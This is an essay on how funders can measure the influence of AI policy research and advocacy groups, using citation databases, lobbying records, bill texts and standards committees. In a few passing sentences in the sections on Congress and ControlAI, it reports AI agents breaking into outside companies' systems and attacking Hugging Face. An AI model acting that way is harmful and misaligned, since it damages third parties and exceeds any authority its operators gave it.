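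Citation counts also vary by country and language. Murat and colleagues found that English documents make up 67% of Overton's collection but supply 83% of its scholarly references. Governments in Japan and China often cite local literature in local languages, which is hard for the software to match. A group whose papers Chinese officials read closely could therefore have almost no policy citations in Overton.

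Many policy citations come from documents that no government wrote. Governments publish 86% of the documents in the database, but only 4.7% of those cite any scholarly work, compared with 31% of think-tank documents. Given the size of each group, these rates imply that governments account for only about half of the documents that cite research, and think tanks for about a quarter. Evaluators should therefore check who cited the work as well as the total, since a think tank can get a fair number of policy citations from other think tanks.

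Even a few policy citations put a paper in a minority. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) found that policy documents in the database Overton had cited just under 5% of the papers with a DOI in Scopus, a large index of academic publications. Szomszor and Adie (2022) found in *Overton* that, of the papers from 2010 to 2014 with at least one policy citation, 58% had exactly one and 3.4% had ten or more. With numbers this small, the difference between a group with two citations and a group with four is probably mostly chance.

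Another reason changes over time are hard to interpret is that the number of documents has grown. Szomszor and Adie analysed 4.5 million, and the 2025 copy has almost four times as many. A group's citation total would probably have risen even if officials' interest in its work had not. Citations also arrive late. The research that policy documents cite is about ten years old on average, whereas a typical grant lasts a few years. The delay is probably shorter in AI policy, but a funder who looks at citations when a grant ends will still miss most of them.

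The natural remedy is to compare each paper with others from the same field and year. Szomszor and Adie wanted at least 250 cited papers for each comparison. Economics and finance met that threshold in 95% of cases, but computer science in only 27.5%.

### Do more citations mean more influence?

Szomszor and Adie tested this against two other measures. The first was what British researchers had told their funders about their influence on policy. Across 67,702 publicly funded projects, the correlation between these reports and Overton's citations was 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This means that one measure accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. The correlation ranged from 0.22 for projects funded by the environmental research council to 0.66 for those funded by the engineering council. Only 7% of projects reported any policy influence, so a few heavily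 cited projects may have produced some of the higher figures.

The second measure was the UK's 2014 research assessment, in which panels graded universities' accounts of how their research had affected the wider world. In economics, departments with more highly cited research tended to get better grades (a correlation of up to 0.52). In law, and in politics and international studies, which are closer to AI governance, no correlation was statistically significant. The panels graded every kind of effect and published only overall grades, so this isn't a fair test of policy influence alone. Overton's owner paid for the study and Overton's founder co-wrote it, so the weak results are more persuasive than the strong ones.

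I would be wrong, then, to treat a high count as proof and a low count as failure.

 A citation is better used as a lead: it gives the evaluator a named document, and often a named official, to ask about.

### Who cites whom

Large studies of American documents show that citations also depend heavily on politics. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) combined Overton's data with a database of scientific papers. It found that documents from Democratic-controlled congressional committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

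The two sides also cite different papers. Only 5% to 6% of the cited papers were cited by both parties, compared with the 12% to 13% expected if party made no difference. In one pair of reports on the minimum wage, the left-of-centre Urban Institute mostly cited work on who gains and loses income, and the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute cited work on jobs. The two reports cited 62 papers between them, and only one appeared in both. Furnas and Wang (2026) combined the two kinds of document in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*. Of nearly 200,000 papers, 6.7% were cited by both sides, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics, united in science*.

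Think tanks' own reports show a similar pattern. In a preprint, *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) tracked citations among about 2 million documents from 1998 to 2021. Among policy documents that drew on scientific papers, American government bodies cited those from think tanks more often than those from any other kind of source. But congressional committees favoured think tanks aligned with the party in control. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and right-leaning think tanks cited their own side more than twice as often as the other.

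An AI policy group with ties to one party may lose congressional citations after an election, even if its work is as good as before. Citations from the other party are rarer and so are more informative to an evaluator. Committee documents also include witnesses' prepared statements, so a researcher who testifies and cites her own paper can add to her institute's congressional citation count.

Kim and colleagues also found that think tanks whose reports cite science more often are more central in the citation network. They treat this centrality as a sign of influence, but it is influence over other think tanks. They also don't show that citing more science would make a think tank more central. Both datasets stop in 2021, before much of today's AI policy work, and neither study looks at AI policy separately.

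### Why reputation rankings were criticised

Some funders prefer to ask people who know the field. From 2009 to 2021 the University of Pennsylvania published the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which ranked institutes by surveying academics, officials, journalists, donors and think-tank staff. A high rank mostly showed that an institute was already well known. Critics objected that hardly anyone could judge hundreds of institutes in dozens of categories, so respondents would tend to pick famous names. Think tanks also asked their supporters to vote for them, and the lists included campaign groups that few people would call think tanks.

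In 2013 Julia Clark and David Roodman of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, proposed an alternative based on web traffic, social media followers, news mentions and academic citations, adjusted for size. Anyone could check these figures, but Clark and Roodman claimed only to measure public profile.

Public profile can be a poor guide to expertise. *Ranking Think Tanks in Education Policy* (2025), from CEEP, a research centre at Indiana University, gives organisations and individuals in American education policy separate scores for influence and expertise. Christopher Rufo of the Manhattan Institute came first among individuals for influence but tied for 122nd out of 185 for expertise. The researchers call the exercise inexact, and the scores depend on the measures they chose. Still, a funder who ranked AI policy groups by visibility alone could easily reward the wrong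 ones.

### Requests for advice and impact logs

Requests are harder to inflate than publications, because somebody else has to make them. The Energy for Growth Hub records when senior officials ask for its input, when its staff testify to Congress, and when policymakers, journalists and funders cite its work. The Hub treats these as signs that it is well placed to influence a decision. Moss warns against adding them up, because ten appearances before a subcommittee may matter less than one request from the White House for a five-minute call.

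The Hub makes its main claims in short "impact stories", which it writes when powerful people have used its work to change something. Each explains what changed, who else helped and why the change should bring cheaper or more reliable power. One story concerns the US International Development Finance Corporation, which Congress created to invest in developing countries. Moss and a Hub board member first proposed the idea, and the Hub says the legislation followed their blueprint. An outsider can check part of this by comparing the blueprint with the legislation. In another story, about the end of the corporation's ban on nuclear projects, the Hub credits two allied groups, Third Way and ClearPath.

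Moss calls a changed rule "impact", though it is only an outcome, and he accepts that any effects beyond it are much harder to prove. The Hub also chooses which stories to tell, so readers see about ten successes and don't know how many attempts failed. Several of its partners use the same stories in their own reports, so a funder of several groups could count one success more than once.

An AI governance group could keep most of the benefit and reduce these problems by writing a log as events happen. Each entry would give the date, the official's question, the advice, any later decision, the other groups involved and a person who could confirm the account. The log should include advice that officials ignored, so that the funder can calculate a success rate.

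### Did papers on training compute lead to the rules?

Adopted recommendations look like the best evidence, and the rules on training compute are a good test of that. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2023 EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

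Several well-known papers recommend thresholds of this kind, but some came too late to have caused either rule. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry and colleagues, appeared in February 2024, and Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* in May 2024. The EU published the final Act in July 2024, so a program comparing publication dates would place both papers before the law, but the negotiators had already settled the figure in December 2023. The researchers may have advised officials earlier, but showing that would require a record of the advice.

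*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, appeared in July 2023, almost four months before the order and early enough to have influenced it. It offered 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold. The match with the order's threshold is only weak evidence that the paper contributed. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, then among the largest models, at about 2 × 10^25, so anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but none of the existing ones might well have rounded up to 10^26. Suppose an evaluator starts at a 0.3 probability that the paper contributed, and thinks the chance of a match is 0.6 if it did and 0.4 if it didn't. By the formula used in process tracing, the match raises her estimate only to 0.18 / 0.46, or about 0.39.

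The documents don't settle the question, because neither the order nor the Act cites a research paper for its number. The European Commission said at the time that it chose 10^25 because it would capture the most advanced models then available, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. That reason depends on estimates of what companies had already built, and an official could have reached it without reading any proposal for a threshold.

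A participant's account gives stronger evidence for the American order, though it points to a different organisation. In December 2023 the news outlet Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, had played a key part in drafting the order, including the reporting requirements for the most powerful models. Politico relied on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. This supports a claim that RAND contributed to the requirement, but doesn't show who chose the number. Dated drafts of the order or interviews with the officials who wrote it might show that.

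President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, so an impact log that recorded a win in 2023 would have needed a correction. But California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

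## How can a funder tell whether advocacy moved lawmakers?

Advocates work closer to decisions than researchers do, so their records consist mostly of meetings, endorsements and votes. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington group that pressed Congress for binding safety rules, published an unusually full record, which its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in 2025 for a fundraising appeal. He reported 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events and 46 pieces of news coverage that CAIP neither paid for nor published. Three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, and three had quoted its endorsement in press releases. About six full-time-equivalent staff did this work in under two years.

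| CAIP's figure | What it shows | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 406 meetings | Offices were willing to listen | No, because Congress keeps no public register of such meetings |
| 20 events | CAIP could organise a briefing | Partly, from invitations and photographs |
| 46 pieces of earned media | Journalists thought CAIP worth quoting | Yes |
| Three press releases | A bill's sponsor wanted CAIP's name beside it | Yes |
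| Three accepted edits | An office changed its text on CAIP's advice | No, unless CAIP names the office |

CAIP's meetings usually lasted half an hour, so 406 of them come to about 200 hours of conversation. The total doesn't show whether CAIP met about 400 offices once each or about 50 offices eight times each. Green-Lowe conceded that even an unwelcome group can often get a meeting with a junior staffer, because humouring the group is easier than offending it. He put more weight on meetings with senior staff, such as legislative directors and committee lawyers, and on offices that approached CAIP first. Several offices had asked for proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, which Congress has to pass, and CAIP had submitted 15. A funder could later check how many of those 15 were in the final laws, which would be a better test than the meeting count because CAIP gave the total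 before it knew how many would succeed.

The media count is easy to check but doesn't show whether the coverage helped. Green-Lowe claimed that journalists had stopped treating AI safety advocates as a front for billionaires and started discussing their proposals. An evaluator could test this by asking two readers to score the articles' tone with the dates removed.

An endorsement in a press release usually comes after the office has written its bill, so it can't have affected the first draft. It may still matter if no other organisation endorses the bill. For example, CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing a bill to spend $5 million on customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. A funder can attribute that support to CAIP, but can't tell from the endorsement alone whether it won the bill any votes.

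The accepted edits are the best evidence on the list, because somebody outside CAIP changed a document. Green-Lowe said the edits would, for example, strengthen a safety office or protect its officials' financial independence. He refused to name the offices because that would seriously breach Washington's norms. Advocates who broke those norms would probably lose access, so groups can't publish their best evidence. A funder who relies only on public evidence will therefore tend to favour groups that get quoted over groups that write clauses.

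A funder can get round much of this by asking to see the evidence in private. CAIP could show the dated email suggesting the wording, along with the drafts from before and after. The funder should also ask how many suggested edits lawmakers' offices rejected, since three accepted edits would be impressive out of five suggestions but not out of a hundred.

None of the edited bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, but most bills fail in any Congress. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues sampled from those Washington lobbyists were working on. After four years, policy had not changed at all on about 60% of them. The side with more money didn't reliably win. Defenders of the status quo have an advantage because a bill must pass many stages and they can stop it at any of them.

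A failed bill is weak evidence that the group working on it was unskilled. Suppose 90% of bills fail when a skilled group works on them and 97% fail when an unskilled one does. If an evaluator thinks a group has a 30% chance of being skilled, a failed bill should lower that only to about 28%. A funder who judges advocates after a two-year grant will see mostly failures, even if the advocates are skilled.

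### A ladder for lawmakers

Since so few bills pass, funders also want to know whether lawmakers are moving towards supporting one. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) proposes four levels for judging this, shown in the table. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, does this kind of advocacy himself and told readers to discount his argument accordingly. The table's third column adds signs that an evaluator could look for.

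| Level | Segerie's description | A sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 0, aware | Knows that serious people think there is a big problem | Mentions the risk in an interview without a prompt |
| 1, convinced | Believes that AI could threaten humanity's survival | States the view in a speech or hearing |
| 2, engaged | Actively pushes for safety | Sponsors a bill or calls a hearing |
| 3, champion | Pushes even at some cost, or alone | Opposes their own party's leaders on the issue |

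Segerie puts roughly three members of Congress on the top level, including Senators Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders. Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to require testing of advanced AI before release, while the Republican administration was pushing in the opposite direction. In September 2026, Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

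A commenter on Segerie's post suggested eight levels instead, with lawmakers who agree in private on a separate level from those who have said so in public. Evaluators should keep that distinction because outsiders can check only public statements, even though advocates often see the private change.

Segerie also reported that 40 current members of Congress had publicly discussed either loss of control of AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He later gave the figure as 39 (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats). He attributed the count to a tracker by "AIPN", apparently the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, but didn't explain what a member has to say to be counted. One passing mention of AGI might be enough. Members who lose interest may also stay on the list, in which case the total would fall only when somebody leaves Congress.

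His growth figures don't fit together either, unless the rise was slow at first and then sped up, in which case the faster rate describes only the recent part. He wrote that the total had risen from "a handful" in early 2023 and was doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, it would have doubled about seven times by mid-2026, enough to turn one member into 128. Growth from five members to 40 takes only three doublings, or one about every 13 months.

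*What Washington Says About AGI* used a different method and got about half the total. It had one language model search the web for every member's statements and another score them. It found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously, but warned that the results were subjective and noisy. The 20 include two Republican representatives, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, whose only stated worry is that China might build AGI first. Counting them as successes for safety advocacy would be a mistake, because that worry could as easily lead them to oppose regulation. A reporter who built a third database, for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, found that members' views now largely follow party lines, with most Democrats wanting more safeguards and most Republicans fewer. The number of members who talk about AI could therefore rise while a bill became less likely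 to pass.

Even a well-made count wouldn't show who caused the rise. Segerie conceded that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and the White House meeting that followed may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risks than all civil-society groups combined. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that in September 2026 members of both parties were floating new AI bills after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. The count would probably have risen that summer even without any advocacy.

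Some statements show signs of where they came from. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quoted an exchange from a June 2025 House hearing in which Representative Jill Tokuda told a witness, Mark Beall, that his testimony made clear how large a threat superintelligence posed. She then asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. US Congress (2025) published a transcript of the hearing. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* identifies Beall as the AI Policy Network's president of government affairs. Tokuda's question is good evidence that Beall gave her material for it. But members routinely base questions on a witness's written statement, so an evaluator should check whether she raised the subject again without a witness to prompt her.

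### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has made the best-documented attempt to move lawmakers up such a ladder. It began briefing members of the UK's parliaments in September 2024 with no contacts there. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, who gave the briefings, reported more than 150 meetings by February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductory, and in 126 of those she met the parliamentarian in person rather than only the staff. This breakdown is much more informative than CAIP's figure of 406. It also shows that few of the meetings were follow-ups, although Segerie argues that politicians change their minds only after hearing a message several times.

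At each briefing, ControlAI asked the politician to sign a public statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The paper puts the share of politicians who signed after a meeting at about 48.5%, excluding those who already supported the campaign. It was written by lgonza and a co-author, who both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and who declared the conflict of interest.

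ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings. At a conversion rate of 48.5%, those meetings would account for about 78 of the 125 signatories, so something like a third or more must have signed by another route. Some may have followed a colleague's example, which would be a success for the campaign, and others may have agreed with it all along. The rate also covers only politicians who were curious enough to meet, so ControlAI could not expect to convert half of those who never replied to an invitation.

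A politician's signature on the statement is fair evidence that they have reached level 0, and weaker evidence of level 1. The statement notes that Nobel laureates and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. It also says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver its promise of binding regulation. A Labour MP could sign it while asking only for what the party's 2024 manifesto had offered. More than a hundred people signed, but the staffers and MPs who first saw the draft had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", so signing probably took some nerve, at least early on.

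lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest and cheapest. On their figures, Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI gained more than 90 with about three staff working on it. The result depends on who counts as a parliamentarian, though. Only about half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories are MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. It had well-connected leaders and a public that already agreed with it, so ControlAI may still have done better with what it had. But the People's Pledge contributed to an actual referendum, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, another of the eight, was followed by the Climate Change Act in three and a half years. Fast recruitment is worth most if it leads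 to something like that.

ControlAI's supporters have since acted on the issue. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drawn up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. A week later more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one was expected to go little further than its second reading on 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

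The dates help separate ControlAI's influence from that of the news. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, after the 125 politicians had signed, so the attack can't explain their signatures. It may explain much of the support for the ban in September. An evaluator could check how many of those who wrote to Burnham had signed ControlAI's statement by May. If most had, the earlier briefings probably made them more receptive to the ban; if most hadn't, the incidents probably had more influence. García Martínez herself named the spread of deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress as outside causes of the earlier growth.

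ControlAI's methods would also have allowed something close to an experiment. Three staff can't contact hundreds of backbenchers at once, so ControlAI could have chosen the order by lot and compared the politicians it had already approached with those still waiting. Because legislators talk to each other, the difference would have understated the effect, but it would still have been better evidence than a conversion rate. The group now has other chances to try this. Its head, Andrea Miotti, reported in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, as well as more than 90 US congressional offices. He also wrote that its work "led to" hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian parliament. The witness lists show that ControlAI's people testified, but not why the committee held the hearings.

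### Records that advocates don't write

Meeting registers and lobbying disclosures are useful because the group under evaluation can't choose what goes into them. The European Commission requires its commissioners and senior officials to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, used those records to count 97 meetings about AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry (including 10 with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics, as Segerie reports.

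British ministers publish their meetings too. According to lgonza, the records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 meetings about AI with industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all non-industry groups combined had 28. These figures can't show how much ControlAI did, because it spent its time on backbench MPs and peers, whose meetings nobody has to publish.

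Registers measure access, which doesn't reliably predict results. Industry had seven times as many Commission meetings as civil society in 2023, yet that December EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which many of the same companies had lobbied to weaken. The companies won concessions but did not stop the Act. Registers are more useful for checking specific claims. If a think tank says it persuaded a commissioner's team in March, the register should show an earlier meeting between them. A missing entry would count against the claim, though the two might have spoken at a conference or by phone.

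In the United States, registered lobbyists file quarterly reports of their spending, the bills they worked on and the chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the members of Congress they met or say which side they took. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now lobby on AI. Some are presumably asking for more regulation and others for less.

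Headcounts mislead in a similar way. García Martínez quoted a tally of 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Comparing that with the 56 AI policy advocates in Green-Lowe's count overstates the gap, because Amazon's 126 lobbyists also work on tax, labour law and deliveries. Research groups often have nobody who lobbies for enough of the week to have to register, so they can brief Congress regularly without appearing in the lobbying files.

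### Comparing bill texts

A law's text and earlier drafts are public, so an evaluator can see which ideas survived. For example, an evaluator could compare two California bills on the most powerful AI models, both written by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
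|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Legal duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm | Yes | No |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

The comparison shows that the transparency rules survived and the stronger duties did not. To find out who was responsible, the evaluator looks for the earliest dated proposal of each surviving clause, then checks who else had proposed it. This is easier in California than in Congress because organisations can officially sponsor bills there. The youth-led group Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm also sponsored SB 1047, and the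 Secure AI Project also sponsored SB 53.

Those groups have a good claim to have contributed, but other influences could also explain what became law. After the veto, an expert group that Newsom had convened published a report in June 2025 recommending transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Newsom was more likely to sign a bill that followed his own experts' advice. The whistleblower clause also appears in both bills, so perhaps Wiener would have kept it anyway. The expert group also favoured outside checks on companies, and an intermediate draft of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. An evaluator who read only the signed law would miss the influence of both the advocates who got the audit clause added and the opponents who had it removed.

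The clearest documented influence on SB 1047 came from a company, Anthropic. In July 2024 it wrote to Wiener asking him, among other things, to drop a proposed new regulator and to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred. The August amendments made both changes, and Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's suggestions. The evidence is a dated letter, a matching change to the text and an acknowledgement from the bill's author. CAIP's accepted edits may be just as real, but outsiders can't tell without such an acknowledgement.

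### Who defeated the moratorium?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from the bill. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, musicians, trade unions and AI safety organisations. All of them could truthfully tell their donors that they had campaigned against it and won, whether or not they had changed any votes.

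The size of the majority makes it harder to assign credit. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once he had lost, so the 99 votes for removal include some from senators whom nobody had persuaded. The result would almost certainly have been the same if any one group had stayed out of the campaign, so a plain counterfactual would give no group any credit (the second section describes a way round this). The moratorium's opponents were also defending the status quo, which Baumgartner and his colleagues found usually wins.

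The evening before the vote offers better evidence. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and artists. She then abandoned it, and the moratorium's remaining support collapsed within hours. She said the text would let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. Her explanation suggests that child-safety groups and the music industry, a large employer in her state, influenced her more than groups worried about catastrophic risk did. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, but an AI safety group that claims a large share of the credit should be able to say what it did to change Blackburn's mind or to influence someone who changed it.

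The win was also less final than it looked. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A funder who had recorded the July vote as a permanent success would have had to revise that assessment within six months.

### Election spending

Advocates on both sides also try to change who sits in Congress. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million through two new super PACs, according to García Martínez. Super PACs can spend without limit on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. She wrote that the companies and investors wanted to unseat politicians who did not support AI development enough, a strategy the cryptocurrency industry had used before. Groups that favour regulation have set up committees of their own.

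Such committees like to publish win rates, which are easy to inflate. More than nine in ten House members who seek re-election usually win, so a committee that backs popular incumbents will have a high win rate even if its money changes nothing. Suppose committee A supports 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning without its help, and 38 win. Committee B supports ten who each had a 40% chance without its help, and six win. A's win rate is 95% and B's is 60%, but A's candidates won only as many seats as expected, while B's won two more.

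Even B's result may be luck. If the money had no effect, ten such candidates would still win six or more seats about one time in six. A funder would need results from several elections, or many close races, to tell whether a committee had helped its candidates or was just lucky. The starting probabilities also have to come from forecasts published before the committee spent anything, because later forecasts may take its spending into account.

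A funder can learn more from the margin of an election than from its winner alone. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran for Congress in 2026 and lost after AI industry money paid for attacks on him. A commenter on Segerie's post said he lost by four points when earlier expectations had been ten to fifteen, which would suggest that the attacks failed to hurt him or even helped. This is one person's account, and the gap might have narrowed for reasons unrelated to AI, but an evaluator who recorded only the loss would not have known to ask whether the attacks worked. Neither win rates nor margins would show whether the spending also affected politicians who weren't targeted but saw what happened to a colleague and kept quiet about AI.

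For a funder who cares about policy, the best evidence is what candidates do after the election. CAIP endorsed two candidates for Congress who promised to promote AI safety. One of them, Republican incumbent Tom Kean Jr., later sent AI companies' chief executives pointed questions about their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe said that the letter echoed wording from CAIP's survey of candidates. CAIP's endorsement probably had little to do with Kean's victory, but anyone with the survey and the letter can compare them to judge whether he took the words from CAIP.

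## How can influence on technical standards be measured?

Technical standards can explain what the general words of an AI law require of engineers. The EU's AI Act, for example, obliges providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to run a quality management system, but leaves much of the detail to standards. A group that changes one clause of a standard may affect more companies than a group whose paper a minister cites, but its influence is harder to prove because committees write standards mostly in private.

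### How a committee makes an AI standard

The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. A member usually proposes a new standard (a "work item"), and the members vote on whether to start it. Experts then write drafts in a working group, where a convenor runs the meetings and an editor looks after the text. The members comment on the formal drafts. The enquiry draft, the last one open to major changes, passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

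The European counterpart is JTC 21, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The European Commission formally requests harmonised standards for particular parts of the AI Act. JTC 21's experts draft them, the public can comment in an enquiry, and the members of CEN and CENELEC hold a formal vote. The Commission then assesses each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference is published, regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the Act.

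Civil-society groups can take part in standard-setting at several stages. Before drafting of the standards began, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) joined the group that prepared for the AI standardisation request and commented on the Commission's 2022 draft of the request, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*. During drafting, a group's staff can join a national standards body's committee, which may appoint them as experts, or the group can seek liaison status, which lets it comment but not vote. During the public enquiry, anyone can comment on a draft through a national body. After the Official Journal has published the standard's reference, only a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, so a group would have to persuade one of them to do so.

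An evaluator could follow a group's work through seven indicators.

| Indicator | What it shows | Is there a public record? |
|---|---|---|
| Seats held | The group can attend | No, the member list is on a closed platform |
| Editor or convenor roles | The committee trusts the group's expert | Partly, since standards bodies and the Commission name some |
| Comments submitted | The group did the work | Only if the group publishes its own |
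| Comments accepted | The committee agreed to a change | No |
| Clauses traceable to a proposal | The group's idea survived | Partly, since outsiders can read the enquiry draft and the final text |
| Reference in EU law | Following the standard counts as following the law | Yes |
| Use by companies | The standard may affect practice | Partly, since some companies announce certificates |

### Who sits on the committees

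Even the number of seats is disputed. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21, of whom 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55%. About 13 members (9%) came from civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

The European Commission gave a different account in February 2026, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both claims could be true. If Corporate Europe Observatory had left out the consultants, its 55% would have fallen to 38%, and some consultants may have described themselves as independent in the questionnaire. Nobody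 outside the committee can check, because the results are on its closed platform, and the Commission didn't say how many experts had answered. The platform's member list gives only the national body that appointed each expert.

Counting seats also gives the same score to an organisation that takes an active part and one that doesn't. Four organisations that receive EU money to represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers all follow JTC 21's work. The Commission described the consumer body, ANEC, as very active, with experts in every working group, but wrote that ECOS, the environmental one, seemed to be monitoring the work without joining the technical discussions.

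Convenors have more influence than ordinary members because they decide how a meeting spends its time. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs a task group on inclusiveness. But a convenor is supposed to be neutral, so the role is better evidence that an organisation is trusted than that it influenced any particular clause. An evaluator shouldn't count Small Business Standards as a safety advocate, because small firms often want rules that are cheap to follow.

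A private funder should also ask who would have held the seat without its grant. The EU pays these four organisations a combined average of about €4.2 million a year for work on all standards, not only those on AI, so some of them would probably attend anyway. A new grant may make more difference to a group without such funding.

### Comments, and how counting them goes wrong

Comments on drafts are more direct evidence of influence on a standard's text. ISO and IEC use a standard form on which a national body identifies the clause, says whether its comment is general, technical or editorial, and proposes new wording. The committee then records its response. A group with these forms could calculate the share of its comments that were accepted, and an evaluator could see which words had changed.

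The acceptance rate means little unless somebody reads the comments. Suppose group A submits 200 comments and the committee accepts 150, nearly all of them corrections to grammar or cross-references. Group B submits ten and the committee accepts one, which changes "should" to "shall" in a clause on testing. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so group B has changed what a company must do to claim that it follows the standard, even though its acceptance rate is 10% and group A's is 75%.

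Mobile-phone standards show how easily counts of contributions can be distorted. 3GPP, the partnership that writes the 3G, 4G and 5G standards, publishes the papers that companies submit to its meetings, and analysts have used them to rank companies. Huawei usually submits papers jointly with its chip subsidiary HiSilicon, so a ranking by company name can count one paper twice. A company can also split one proposal into several. One of 3GPP's main radio working groups limits how many papers a company may submit on an agenda item, which suggests that the volume had become a burden. However, the technology's growing complexity would have produced more papers anyway.

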